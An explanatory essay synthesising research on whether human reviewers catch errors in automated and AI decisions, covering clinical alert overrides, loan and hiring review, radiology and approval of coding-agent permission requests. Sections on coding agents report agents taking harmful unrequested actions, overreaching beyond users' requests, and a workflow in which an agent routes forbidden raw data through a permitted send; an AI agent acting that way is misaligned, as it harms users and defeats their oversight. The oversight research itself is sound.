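A clerk who notices a problem still has to act on it. In many workflows, a reviewer must explain an override but can agree with a click. If the explanation takes ten minutes and a review takes 72 seconds, explaining one override takes as long as about eight reviews. If the clerk is only 30 percent sure that the software is wrong and her manager counts completed files, it makes sense for her to agree, even though that may be worse for the applicant.

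Spatola (2026) argues in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that time pressure, productivity targets and approval from superiors can make deferring to the system a rational choice, because the drawbacks of questioning it seem to outweigh the benefits of checking. Spatola, a social psychologist, also reports that tools that give direct answers led people to rely on them more over time, and that these people then missed even obvious errors. That research did not test justification requirements, so the effect of the ten-minute explanation is an inference.

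Manzey and colleagues suggest another reason for agreement, also as a conjecture. People may find an error more tolerable if they made it by following an automated system than by ignoring one. This bias is protective with alarms, where following the system means acting on a possible danger, but with loan recommendations, following the system lets its errors through.

If incentives cause the check to fail, reviewers should override the AI less often as the explanation required for an override gets longer, even where there are few cases and errors are common. Hiring more reviewers wouldn't help much if each override still counted against the person who made it. A bank could also require reviewers to explain why they agree with the AI, but that would take up time they are already short of.

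### What high stakes can offset

The formula for true alarms does not include stakes, but in practice high stakes can lead to more false alarms. According to *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (2019), designers of safety-critical systems usually set alarm thresholds very low to miss as little as possible. Suppose the bank's alarm were set this way and caught 99 percent of bad cases but flagged 20 percent of good ones. If 0.1 percent of cases were bad, only about 0.5 percent of its alarms would be true.

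This can still be the right design. In *The smoke detector principle*, Nesse (2018) explains that frequent false alarms are worth accepting when responding is a small burden and missing a danger does great harm. If 1.8 percent of alarms are true, responding to every one is worthwhile once a missed error is more than about 57 times as bad as having to respond. A strike on the wrong building easily exceeds that threshold. Getting people to keep responding is difficult, and Manzey and colleagues recommend making the response mandatory where a miss would be far worse than a false alarm and nobody can verify the alarm. Airline pilots, for example, normally have to obey every collision warning.

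When the stakes are high, lack of time is the easiest of these mechanisms to offset, because more reviewers are worth the money. At €40 an hour, the five reviewers at the loan desk cost €8,000 a week, or €800 for each of the ten errors they are assumed to catch. Fifty reviewers would cost €80,000, which is also €800 per error if they catch all 100, and more if they catch fewer. The bank should therefore hire the other 45 only if the average wrong decision does at least €800 of harm. Strikes would justify the expense, but hiring more reviewers doesn't allow more time for a decision when a missile is seconds away.

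High stakes only partly solve the attention problem. Kunar and colleagues had untrained volunteers search mammograms, and those who first read about the task's medical importance missed fewer cancers without raising more false alarms. Signing a pledge to do their best made no difference in the mammogram task. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent, 2023) reports that higher rewards for finding rarer targets reduced the effect of rarity, but rarity still influenced people more than the reward did. In Bliss's experiment, more urgent alarms changed response rates only modestly. The radiologists whom Evans and colleagues tested presumably knew what a missed cancer could mean, but they still missed 30 percent of cancers.

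A reviewer's incentives depend on whether a mistake has consequences for her too. A wrongful strike may lead to an investigation that names the officer, while a wrongly refused loan may never be discovered. Fear of an investigation could make the officer check more carefully, but she could have less reason to do so if her superiors would demand a better explanation for refusing a strike than for approving one.

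Reviewing few decisions gives less protection than one might expect. An officer who reviews two strike recommendations a week has plenty of time for each, but if one in a hundred is wrong, as at the loan desk, she will see a wrong one only about once a year.

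## Does approving more outputs make people worse at catching bad ones?

Approving more outputs probably makes people worse at catching bad ones, but that depends on how the workload grows. They catch fewer when several requests reach them at once or when a request contains too little information for them to judge it. The evidence that repetition alone makes them worse is weaker, and there is little sign that a larger total caseload does.

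The best field evidence comes from hospitals, where prescribing software warns doctors about their orders, and from software development, where AI agents ask developers for permission to act. As at the loan desk, the quick click lets the action go ahead, whether a doctor is overriding a warning about a drug or a developer is approving an agent's command. The records seldom show whether the click was right, so most of the figures are rates of dismissal or approval. Only a few studies measured how many bad cases people caught.

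### Why doctors dismiss most warnings

Clinicians override between 49 and 96 percent of warnings from prescribing software, according to an earlier review cited in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017). *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) found almost the same range, 46 to 96 percent, across 23 studies. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports that the software in two Saudi hospitals produced 4.4 million warnings for 5.1 million medications. Clinicians overrode 95 percent of the warnings, and for 37.7 percent nobody recorded a reason.

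People often cite figures like these as proof of alert fatigue, but like the loan clerk's override rate, they don't show how many of the decisions were mistakes. The review *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* warns against equating overrides with fatigue or unsafe care, since the alert may be a duplicate or the doctor may know of an exception.

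Van De Sijpe, Quintens and colleagues (2022), in *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, examined two years of drug interaction warnings at a teaching hospital in Leuven, Belgium. The study included only the 38,409 warnings in the group that the hospital's own experts had rated "very severe". To override one, a doctor had to type a reason and confirm it with a password. Doctors still overrode 88.2 percent. Pharmacists then reviewed 14,320 of the overrides and took no action on 96.8 percent, because they considered the interaction irrelevant or the doctor's reason sound.

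Half of the warnings involved two blood thinners. The software looked for a second drug within seven days before or after a new prescription, so it also warned doctors who had switched a patient from one blood thinner to another. Pharmacists reviewed 8,159 overrides of these warnings and found that the patient was actually on both drugs in 88, or about one in 93. Most of the other warnings involved pairs of drugs that can disturb the heart's rhythm. The software did not use the patient's heart tracing, which doctors had often checked.

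A rough calculation shows that the override rate is a poor measure of how many important warnings doctors miss. The doctors heeded 4,521 warnings. If the pharmacists' 3.2 percent holds for all overrides, including those they did not review, the doctors wrongly dismissed about 1,080. If every warning they heeded was justified, they acted on about four in five of the warnings that mattered, while overriding 88 percent of the total. This estimate is generous, because some of the heeded warnings were probably unnecessary. The pharmacists may also have missed problems, since they read the doctor's explanation first and had half of one full-time post for this and other medication checks.

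Doctors at other hospitals did less well. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, experts judged between 29 and 100 percent of overrides appropriate. For drug interactions alone, the range was 0 to 95 percent, so an average would tell us little. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers American primary care practices that had already screened out many unimportant warnings. Researchers checked eight overrides from each of the 62 clinicians who overrode most often. About a third were inappropriate, and some of these put patients at risk of dangerously low blood pressure or heart damage. In contrast, only 7.3 percent of the 382 warnings examined in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* were clinically relevant, but the researchers had deliberately chosen drugs whose warnings doctors often overrode.

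Five of the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed looked at harm, and all five linked inappropriate overrides to more adverse drug events. So doctors do sometimes dismiss warnings that matter, but it is harder to tell whether they do so because they get so many.

### Several reminders in one visit

Ancker and colleagues tested this using the records of 112 family doctors and nurse practitioners at a network of clinics in and around New York from January 2010 to June 2013. The software showed these clinicians about 1.27 million reminders, for example that a patient was due for a vaccine, and about 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. A typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders a year and accepted about a fifth of them. The typical clinician accepted almost none of the drug warnings. The reminders are better evidence because the acceptance rate for drug warnings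 could hardly fall further.

The researchers distinguished two explanations that people often lump together as alert fatigue. One is overload, in which a clinician gets too much information at once to pick out what matters. The other is desensitization, in which she responds less and less to the same alert as she gets used to it. Overload would call for fewer or better alerts, and desensitization would call for alerts that look new.

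The results for reminders were consistent with overload. For each additional reminder per visit, a clinician was 30 percent less likely to accept any given one. This is a relative drop, so a clinician who accepts 20 percent of reminders at three per visit would accept about 14 percent at four. Over 100 visits, she would accept 60 of 300 reminders in the first case and 56 of 400 in the second. If the extra reminder causes the drop, the 100 added interruptions result in four fewer accepted reminders.

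The number of patients or visits a clinician had in a year made no difference, but this is a crude measure of workload. A full-time doctor has more visits in a year than a part-time one and may have just as many minutes for each. The researchers had no data on time pressure, so their result doesn't contradict the loan desk calculation, in which reviewers fail because they have 72 seconds per case.

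About a quarter of the reminders repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. Acceptance was also 10 percent lower for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of repeats. Clinicians who had overridden a reminder the first time overrode 87.9 percent of its repeats. Those overrides may be sensible, since a patient who refused a vaccine in March is likely to refuse it in May. Ancker and colleagues used repeats as a stand-in for uninformative alerts because nobody could examine more than a million alerts individually.

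An earlier review by van der Sijs and colleagues in 2006, the source of the 49-to-96 percent range, found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the share that clinicians overrode. Bryant and colleagues also found no correlation in 2014. These findings and those from New York can both be true. A hospital with many well-designed warnings may have a lower override rate than one with a few bad ones, and this would hide the effect of adding a useless warning to a particular visit.

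Three other studies that Ancker and colleagues cite support the overload explanation. In one, experts examined overrides of interaction warnings for the blood thinner warfarin, and the only factor they could link to inappropriate overrides was the number of noncritical warnings that arrived at the same time. This comes closest to showing that useless alerts make people miss useful ones. In a randomized trial of public health messages, each additional message per week cut recipients' odds of remembering the content by 41 percent. And when a children's hospital retired irrelevant alerts, its pharmacists' override rate fell from 93 to 86 percent. That drop would be expected even if the pharmacists were no more attentive, because removing irrelevant alerts leaves a larger share of relevant ones.

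The main weakness of the New York study is that it recorded whether clinicians accepted reminders, not whether they should have. It also compared clinicians with one another, and those who received more reminders per visit may have had sicker patients, for whom a vaccine reminder was a low priority that day. The study adjusted only roughly for patients' illnesses.

### One dangerous command in a coding session

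The direct test is to plant a bad case and see who stops it. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a large test of this kind by the AI company Anthropic, whose coding agent, Claude Code, can ask the user's permission before it runs a command. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers to do coding work in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Approving the command did no damage, because only the text had changed.

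Of the testers, 143, or 13.6 percent, refused the command. An automated checker built by Anthropic blocked 89 percent of the same commands, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused 6 that the checker let through.

The testers also did worse as their sessions went on, blocking about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. This is the clearest sign in either field that people catch fewer bad outputs after approving many. But even early in a session they missed about five in six, so the number of requests in the session can't explain most of the failure. Some testers may have learned to click through requests before they joined the study.

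The drop may partly reflect differences between testers, because each saw only one dangerous command and the comparison is between people who saw it early and others who saw it late. Anthropic does not report how the vendor chose when each tester would see it. Those who saw it after 50 requests may have been hastier workers to begin with, or more eager to finish.

Anthropic had a commercial reason to publish these numbers, which appeared in the announcement that the checker would replace manual approval as the default for most individual subscribers and small teams. The company says teams using the checker produce about 25 percent more code changes. The testers also had no files or customers of their own to protect, which probably made them less careful than developers at work, although knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. So 13.6 percent is a poor estimate of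 how often developers would stop a command that could wipe their own projects. But a moderate bias wouldn't close the gap between 13.6 and 89 percent.

Evidence from real use points the same way but is less conclusive. Anthropic had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with the checker. Nobody assigned users to a mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems in person.

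### What people can see when they approve

Claude Code's users approve 97 percent of individual permission requests. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives an earlier figure of 93 percent. As with hospital overrides, a rate this high could be appropriate, since most commands are harmless. The rate also excludes users who have stopped the requests from appearing. By Anthropic's count, 62 percent of users have at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for system commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

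The same users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting a task, so they don't approve everything automatically. A plan is written in ordinary language and concerns something the user has an opinion about, whereas a request to run a command may be a line of code whose effects are hard to work out. But the two rates aren't comparable as measures of vigilance. Users may reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach, and nobody knows how many of the approved plans were bad.

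*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) directly tested how much the content of a request matters. In one example, an agent is told to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file called report.csv, then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both allowed, and nothing in the request shows what is in the file.

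The researchers gave 80 volunteers twelve such requests each, half of them unsafe, and divided them into four groups that saw different amounts of information:

| What the person saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action as well | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
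| The same facts, with the combined effect stated in a sentence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Everyone reviewed the same number of requests, but the share of unsafe ones they stopped rose from 45 to 76 percent. Some of that gain came from rejecting more requests overall, since approval of safe requests also fell a little. With only 20 people per group, the researchers couldn't be sure that the version in the last row was better than the plain log, but the difference between a bare request and a full one is much larger.

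Half of these requests were unsafe, far more than in ordinary work, and people who rarely see a bad request would probably catch fewer. More information also takes longer to read. A developer who gets 100 requests a day would spend about 27 minutes on them at 16 seconds each and 55 minutes at 33 seconds. If she doesn't have the extra half hour, the added information may not help her.

Accident reports show both problems. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) is based on 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of approval requests per session. In 31, the approval request gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code the script contains. Because the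 reports cover only accidents, they can't show how often uninformative requests end well.

Developers' own accounts suggest that they treat approval requests from coding agents differently from other work they check. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use these agents, and 64 percent said they often approved at least one kind of agent action without close review. The share was 61 percent among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, not significantly lower than the 67 percent among the rest. Developers who read the exact code changes before accepting them were more careful about several kinds of action, including destructive commands. The researchers suggest that reading the changes gives people something concrete to check.

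Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 percent said they often approved actions without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who hadn't. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how much and how long people had used agents. The 65 developers who worked on safety-critical systems, where a failure could cause physical or medical harm, reported more unreviewed approvals than other developers for six of the seven kinds of action. The sample was not representative and people may misjudge their own habits, but these answers give some reason to doubt that high stakes keep people attentive.

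### Whether repetition alone wears people down

Ancker and colleagues also looked for desensitization and didn't find it. They followed six reminders from the month each was introduced. If clinicians got used to a reminder, their acceptance of it should have started high and then fallen. This happened with only one, a flu vaccine reminder for patients over 65, and the researchers thought it was probably because patients had gotten their shots elsewhere as the season went on.

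Data on six reminders and 46 clinicians are weak grounds for ruling out a decline in responses. These clinicians already received thousands of reminders a year, so they may have been used to reminders in general before the new ones appeared. Ancker and colleagues also cite a randomized study that did find a decline. Its alerts invited doctors to recruit patients for a clinical trial, and doctors responded to about half of them at first and about 35 percent after 36 weeks.

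Overrides also rose over a much longer period at two Boston hospitals. In *High Override Rate for Opioid Drug-allergy Interaction Alerts*, Topaz, Seger and colleagues (2015) analyzed 342,338 allergy warnings for opioid painkillers from 2004 to 2013. By 2013, doctors were overriding 89.7 percent of these warnings. But 38.2 percent of the recorded reactions were side effects such as an upset stomach, not true allergies. Doctors may have learned that the warnings were often pointless, in which case they were responding to poor information rather than to repetition itself.

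People who work with alerts describe something like desensitization. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026), in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia. Some recognized an alert from its title or color and dismissed it without reading the rest. Some had become more careful after making a mistake, but they tended to return to the old habit once nothing had gone wrong for a while. Many didn't feel tired by the alerts they handled this way, because they thought they could tell at a glance which ones were irrelevant. They may often have been right, since familiarity also makes people better at spotting a useless alert.

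Developers give similar accounts. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. About a third of the 107 said they had become less careful over time. Nearly half said they read requests carefully, and a fifth said they approved them by default. One interviewee complained of having to click something every ten seconds. But 76.6 percent said they looked harder at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra system privileges. If so, developers could become careless about routine requests and still catch many dangerous ones. Anthropic's testers mostly missed the planted command, even though it was meant to be obviously dangerous.

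None of these studies isolated the effect of repetition, which would require varying how many requests a person had already handled while keeping the pace and quality of requests the same. In practice, a developer who gets hundreds of requests a day usually gets them quickly, and most of them are uninformative.

Having fewer requests to review did not make people better at judging them in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), which suggests that the number of requests may not be the main problem. In the study, 113 people who didn't work in software supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or announcing publicly that the user was traveling. Participants who had to decide on all 18 actions approved 40 percent of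 those seven. A second group decided on only ten, because a model had already let eight acceptable actions through, and approved 46 percent of the seven. A third group wrote standing rules in advance about matters such as spending and deleting, which left them about 11 actions to decide on average. They approved 67 percent of the overreaching actions that reached them.

The last figure is partly due to selection, since the rules had already blocked some actions for the people who most wanted to stop them. But this group also let more of the seven through overall, about 60 percent compared with 40 percent for those who decided on everything. Perhaps setting the rules made them feel they had already dealt with the risk, although Yan's experiment didn't test this. Some of the seven were also fairly innocent, such as an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which nearly everyone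 approved.

The exercise took about 11 minutes, too short for anyone to become as jaded as a developer after months of requests, so it can't show whether a lighter load helps people over time. It does suggest that cutting requests by 40 percent won't by itself make people check the remaining ones more carefully.

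## Do people catch AI errors in hiring, lending and benefits decisions?

People catch some of these errors, mostly when they have information about the case that the software lacks. Reviewers who saw only a short profile and a recommendation corrected few errors, and in one experiment they copied the software's racial preferences almost exactly. Loan officers who interviewed applicants routinely overruled their software, but on average the lender gained nothing from these overrides. Radiologists, who can look at the scan themselves, have the best record in these studies.

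A bad recommendation about a person is seldom as obvious as a dangerous command. The software may mispredict, for example by refusing a borrower who would have repaid, and a reviewer might catch this by closely reading that one file. It may also treat a group unfairly, for example by passing over equally good candidates who aren't white. Reviewers who approve files one at a time can miss this, because it often shows only in the pattern across many files.

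### Choosing applicants with a biased adviser

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which does scientific work for EU policymakers, tested professionals on hiring and lending decisions. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports the results, and a shorter paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, describes the method.

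They first had 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany play the applicants. The participants did as many sums as they could in five minutes, to simulate work. They also received a loan worth €4.30, which tripled in value, and chose how much to pay back, to simulate borrowing. The researchers then trained two kinds of AI on the results. The "generic" AI used gender and nationality along with age, education, income and an interview score. It strongly favored men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" AI ignored gender and nationality.

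Next, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each made twelve choices between two applicants. About a third had no AI, a third had the fair AI and a third had the generic AI. The researchers told participants which kind they had and warned users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Participants' pay depended on how well an applicant they had chosen did at the sums or how much the applicant paid back.

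The professionals followed both AIs equally, but only weakly. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The EU Policy Lab (2025), the unit behind the study, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The professionals mostly made their own choices rather than rubber-stamping the AI's, which Gaudeul and colleagues call algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice. Most of them would have earned significantly more by always following either AI.

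This influence was too small to notice in any one decision, but it changed who got chosen over some 5,700 of them. Without AI, the professionals favored women. With the fair AI that preference disappeared, and with the generic AI they favored men. The generic AI also made them less likely to choose Italians.

The fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that professionals overrode it to favor the kinds of people they preferred. But in their own analysis, personal preferences affected choices about as much without any AI, so the human check seems to have left an existing bias in place.

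It is unclear how many errors the professionals should have caught. On the researchers' data, the generic AI predicted performance correctly about 91 percent of the time and the fair one about 85 percent, though both figures may be too high because the researchers did not test the models on new applicants. Discriminating was therefore legally and ethically wrong, but it was not an error by the measure that determined participants' pay. In follow-up interviews, professionals put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, so the same might happen at a real employer with a profitable but biased tool.

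Participants in an American experiment followed their AI much more closely. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people recruited online chose three of five candidates to interview for a job, with four minutes for each set of candidates. Four candidates had equally good résumés, and the fifth lacked the qualifications. Two of the four were white, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic, which participants could tell from names and memberships.

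The researchers invented the AI's recommendations so that they could control the bias. In the moderate version, the AI preferred white candidates as often as three real language models had in a simulation, or preferred the others equally often. In the severe version, it recommended candidates of one race only. For the eight well-paid jobs in the study, the results were:

| What the AI recommended | Chance that a participant favored the white candidates |
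|---|---|
| Nothing | 49% |
| One white and one other candidate | 49% |
| White candidates about 74% of the time | 75% |
| White candidates about 26% of the time | 25% |
| Only white candidates | 90% |
| Only the other candidates | 9% |

Results for eight low-paid jobs were similar, with participants following the severe recommendations about 85 percent of the time. Hiring experience made no detectable difference. Even participants who rated the recommendations as poor shifted toward them in some conditions. The university's announcement, *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), adds that bias fell by 13 percent when participants first took a test of unconscious bias. The paper's evidence for this is weaker, since none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

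The qualified candidates in this experiment were equally good, and choosing three people meant favoring one race, so using the AI's advice to break a tie did no harm in any single choice. The fault was in the pattern across choices, and each participant saw only three sets of recommendations in which to notice it. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people would accept an unqualified candidate because the AI recommended them. Participants did pick the unqualified candidate in 345 of 2,300 trials, but the AI had never recommended that person. The researchers dropped those trials as signs of inattention, so the table describes the more careful responses.

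Several differences could explain why one group nearly ignored the AI and the other nearly copied it. The Europeans knew that their AI might discriminate, and their applicants differed in ways the Europeans cared about. The Americans had a tight time limit and nothing but the AI to separate the candidates. Nobody has varied these conditions one at a time across the two designs.

### Explanations that persuade

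The AI Act requires providers to help overseers interpret a system's output, and explaining each recommendation seems an obvious way to do so. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a Harvard-led field experiment in which 228 evaluators screened 48 early proposals submitted to a global health competition. Some evaluators worked alone, some saw only the AI's recommendation, and some also saw its written reasons. An earlier version, *The Narrative AI Advantage* (2025), reports that 72 of the evaluators were experts and 156 were community volunteers, and that the advice came from OpenAI's GPT-4.

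In a study of 3,002 decisions, screeners with AI were 19 percent more likely to agree with its recommendation, especially when it was to reject. Adding written reasons increased agreement but did not lead to better decisions than the recommendation alone. The researchers attribute the agreement to how persuasive and consistent the text was. A fluent explanation can make a recommendation seem well founded without giving the reader a way to check it.

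Both groups with AI did better than people working alone, so deferring to it helped on balance. But Lane and colleagues found some evidence that written reasons led people to reject unconventional ideas with high potential. The equivalent at a bank would be a creditworthy applicant with an unusual file, such as someone who has just moved from abroad, whose refusal comes with a plausible three-sentence explanation.

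More information does not always have this effect. In Hossain and colleagues' test of agent permissions, people approved fewer unsafe actions when they saw the user's instructions and a log of the agent's actions. They were given facts about the case, whereas Lane's evaluators were given the AI's argument for its own conclusion. Gaudeul and colleagues also gave professionals an explanation, using plus and minus signs to show how each characteristic had affected the AI's grade, but the professionals still disregarded the grade. Explanations in that form may be less persuasive than prose.

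### Loan officers against the machine, and on top of it

Studies comparing human and automated lending mostly favor automation. In *Rise of the Machines*, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025) used a randomized experiment at a car-loan company to compare human underwriting with automated underwriting, in which software decides whether to lend and on what terms. Automated underwriting produced 10.2 percent higher profits and 6.8 percent lower default rates. The two did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but people did worse on riskier and more complex ones. Liu (2022) estimated from past loans that a machine-learning lending rule would raise a small-business lender's profit by at least 38 percent.

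These studies compared people with software, but in a human check, people review what the software recommends. In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of review at a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. The company's AI recommends whether to approve an application, how much to lend, at what rate and for how long. A loan officer then meets online for about half an hour with the applicant and the colleague who took the application, and makes the final decision.

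The AI had recommended refusing 61 percent of the loans these officers approved in 2024. The company wanted officers to override the AI to some extent. Chinese regulators had capped interest rates, so the AI could no longer make up for risk by charging more, and it was refusing so many applicants that the business could not grow.

Chen and colleagues compared the profit on each loan with what it would have been on the AI's terms. The officers' changes lowered profit by an average of about 0.5 percent of the money lent, although they raised it in 52 percent of cases. On a loan of 300,000 yuan, the average reduction was about 1,500 yuan, but the gap between an officer's fairly good decision and a fairly poor one (the upper and lower quartiles) was more than 18,000 yuan.

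Loan officers did better when they recorded information the AI had not weighed, such as an explanation for a past lawsuit or a promise of support from the borrower's family. They did worse on complicated applications, when they had a personal connection to the borrower or to the colleague who had brought in the application, when they were behind their peers in approvals, and late on Fridays, when weekly targets were due. They also did slightly worse during busy hours and in the half hour before dinner, by about 4 to 6 percent of the typical variation between loans.

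In July 2024 the company began explicitly counting defaults in officers' evaluations. After that, the officers' extra knowledge of borrowers helped more and personal connections did less damage, but fatigue and complexity did more damage. Chen and colleagues think the new policy demanded more mental effort. Their data include only approved loans, so they can't tell how many good applicants the officers turned away.

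Human discretion did better in a field experiment by Costello, Down and Mehta (2020), which Chen and colleagues summarize. The suppliers in the experiment all let customers pay later and received advice from an automated system. The researchers gave half of them more freedom to depart from that advice, and those suppliers reduced their credit risk more. The benefit was largest with private clients that had no social media accounts, about which the software presumably had the least information.

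The German research institute HIIG concluded from a case study of lending that human judgment is indispensable, particularly in ambiguous cases, yet Jansen and colleagues found that people did worst on complex ones. These findings seem to conflict partly because cases can be hard for different reasons. Software is better at cases with many interacting numbers, while a person who can ask questions has the advantage when something important is missing from the file.

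### Benefits claims

The evidence on benefits is thinner. Gaudeul and colleagues cite two 2023 studies of public officials, by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc and by Selten and colleagues, among research showing that people rely on AI more when it supports what they already believe. Neither study tested benefits claims. If the finding applies to benefits decisions, an official who suspects a claimant would accept a false fraud alert more readily than a result that cleared the person.

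The best real-world evidence is still the audit of Michigan's unemployment agency, where human reviewers let through many false accusations of fraud. We can't tell from the share of accusations that were wrong how many other false accusations the reviewers stopped.

### Where radiologists do better, and where they don't

Hospitals use AI to look for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs, and a radiologist still reads the scan. *Clinical utility study confirms need for strong AI oversight*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes a study of about 32,500 scans in which the two disagreed on only 2.18 percent. The radiologists were usually right in these disagreements, which suggests they were reading the scans carefully even though they rarely overrode the AI. Clots reported only by the radiologist were real about 85 percent of the time, compared with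 37 percent for those reported only by the AI. Of 3,137 scans that showed a clot, radiologists alone identified about 390 and the AI alone about 94, so giving the radiologists the final say saved about four diagnoses for each one it lost.

Shlomit Goldberg-Stein, who presented the work, noted that it was not a study of diagnostic accuracy. If both the radiologist and the AI missed a clot, there was no disagreement to examine. So the figures show that radiologists are usually right when they object, but they don't measure how many of the AI's errors radiologists accept.

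*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 389 radiologists who read 117,063 scans for clots at a large American health system. The radiologists rejected 30 percent of the clots the AI flagged in the first year they used it, and 12 percent by the second year. The researchers point out that the radiologists may have learned that the AI was usually right, or may have grown used to deferring to it.

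How many flags radiologists should reject depends on how many are false. Research that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite found that such tools catch 88 percent of clots and correctly clear 86 percent of healthy scans. If one scan in ten shows a clot, about 59 percent of a typical tool's flags would be false, and radiologists who rejected 12 percent of flags would be accepting most of the false ones. But a rough calculation from the AuntMinnie figures suggests that only about 6 percent of that tool's flags were false, so rejecting 12 percent would be more than enough. The decline in rejections could therefore be a serious loss of function or an improvement.

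The number of these scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled, from 5.3 to 10.4, and patients' death rates stayed about the same. That makes a disaster unlikely, but death rates are too crude a measure to reveal a modest rise in missed clots. Some radiologists rejected half of the AI's flags, while others accepted nearly all. If their patients were similar, at least one group must often have been wrong.

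People improve on AI most when they can see its mistakes. In *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection*, a study of bleeding in the brain, AI tools raised 293 false alarms and radiologists who could consult them raised 4. The radiologists were right on 99.5 percent of scans and the AI tools on 90.1 percent. A stronger AI left little room for improvement in *The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography*, a study of broken bones. The AI alone was 94.1 percent accurate, and radiologists using it as they saw fit were 93.4 percent accurate. The radiologists found 37 fractures that the AI missed, but missed 57 that it found.

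How often people catch AI errors also varies with the type of error, which an average catch rate would hide. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the second radiologist to read each mammogram corrected 63 percent of the AI's false alarms about large harmless calcium deposits, 46 percent of those about tiny ones and 21 percent of those about harmless masses.

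Mistakes can be worse when the AI wrongly gives the all-clear. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a test with 60 mammograms, in which the AI wrongly cleared 14 and wrongly flagged another 14. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, radiologists typically detected 71 percent of cancers, but only 39 percent when the AI had wrongly given the all-clear. Eye tracking showed that the wrong all-clear also led them to spend less time looking at the cancers, which were visible on the screen.

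### What the better reviewers had

The reviewers who helped had evidence that did not come from the AI. Radiologists had the scan, and the Chinese loan officers had a conversation. The professionals in the Commission's experiment had only six facts about each applicant, all of which the generic AI had also used, so they had little basis for correcting it. A clerk who sees only the data that went into the software is in the same position.

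Expertise without such evidence did not help much. Hiring experience made no difference in the résumé experiment, and the European professionals earned no more with AI advice than without it. Radiologists know more than most reviewers about what they are judging, but they have also had more chance to learn from their mistakes, since later scans and treatment sometimes show whether they were right. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* found that when most of the radiologists contradicted the AI, they were right 76 times out of 86. A single reviewer would probably do worse than the panel.

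A loan officer can learn from bad approvals, because those borrowers default, but she has little chance to get better at spotting wrongful refusals, the errors applicants most need her to catch. Hiring has the same problem, because employers seldom learn how the people they rejected would have done. Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed professionals, who asked for feedback on whether AI-supported decisions had been correct and for guidance on when to override the AI.

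Review time ranged from half an hour for one loan to four minutes for five résumés. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), small groups had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 exam answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. None of these studies varied only the time, so they don't show how much of the difference between good and poor reviewers it explains.

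### From the experiment to the loan desk

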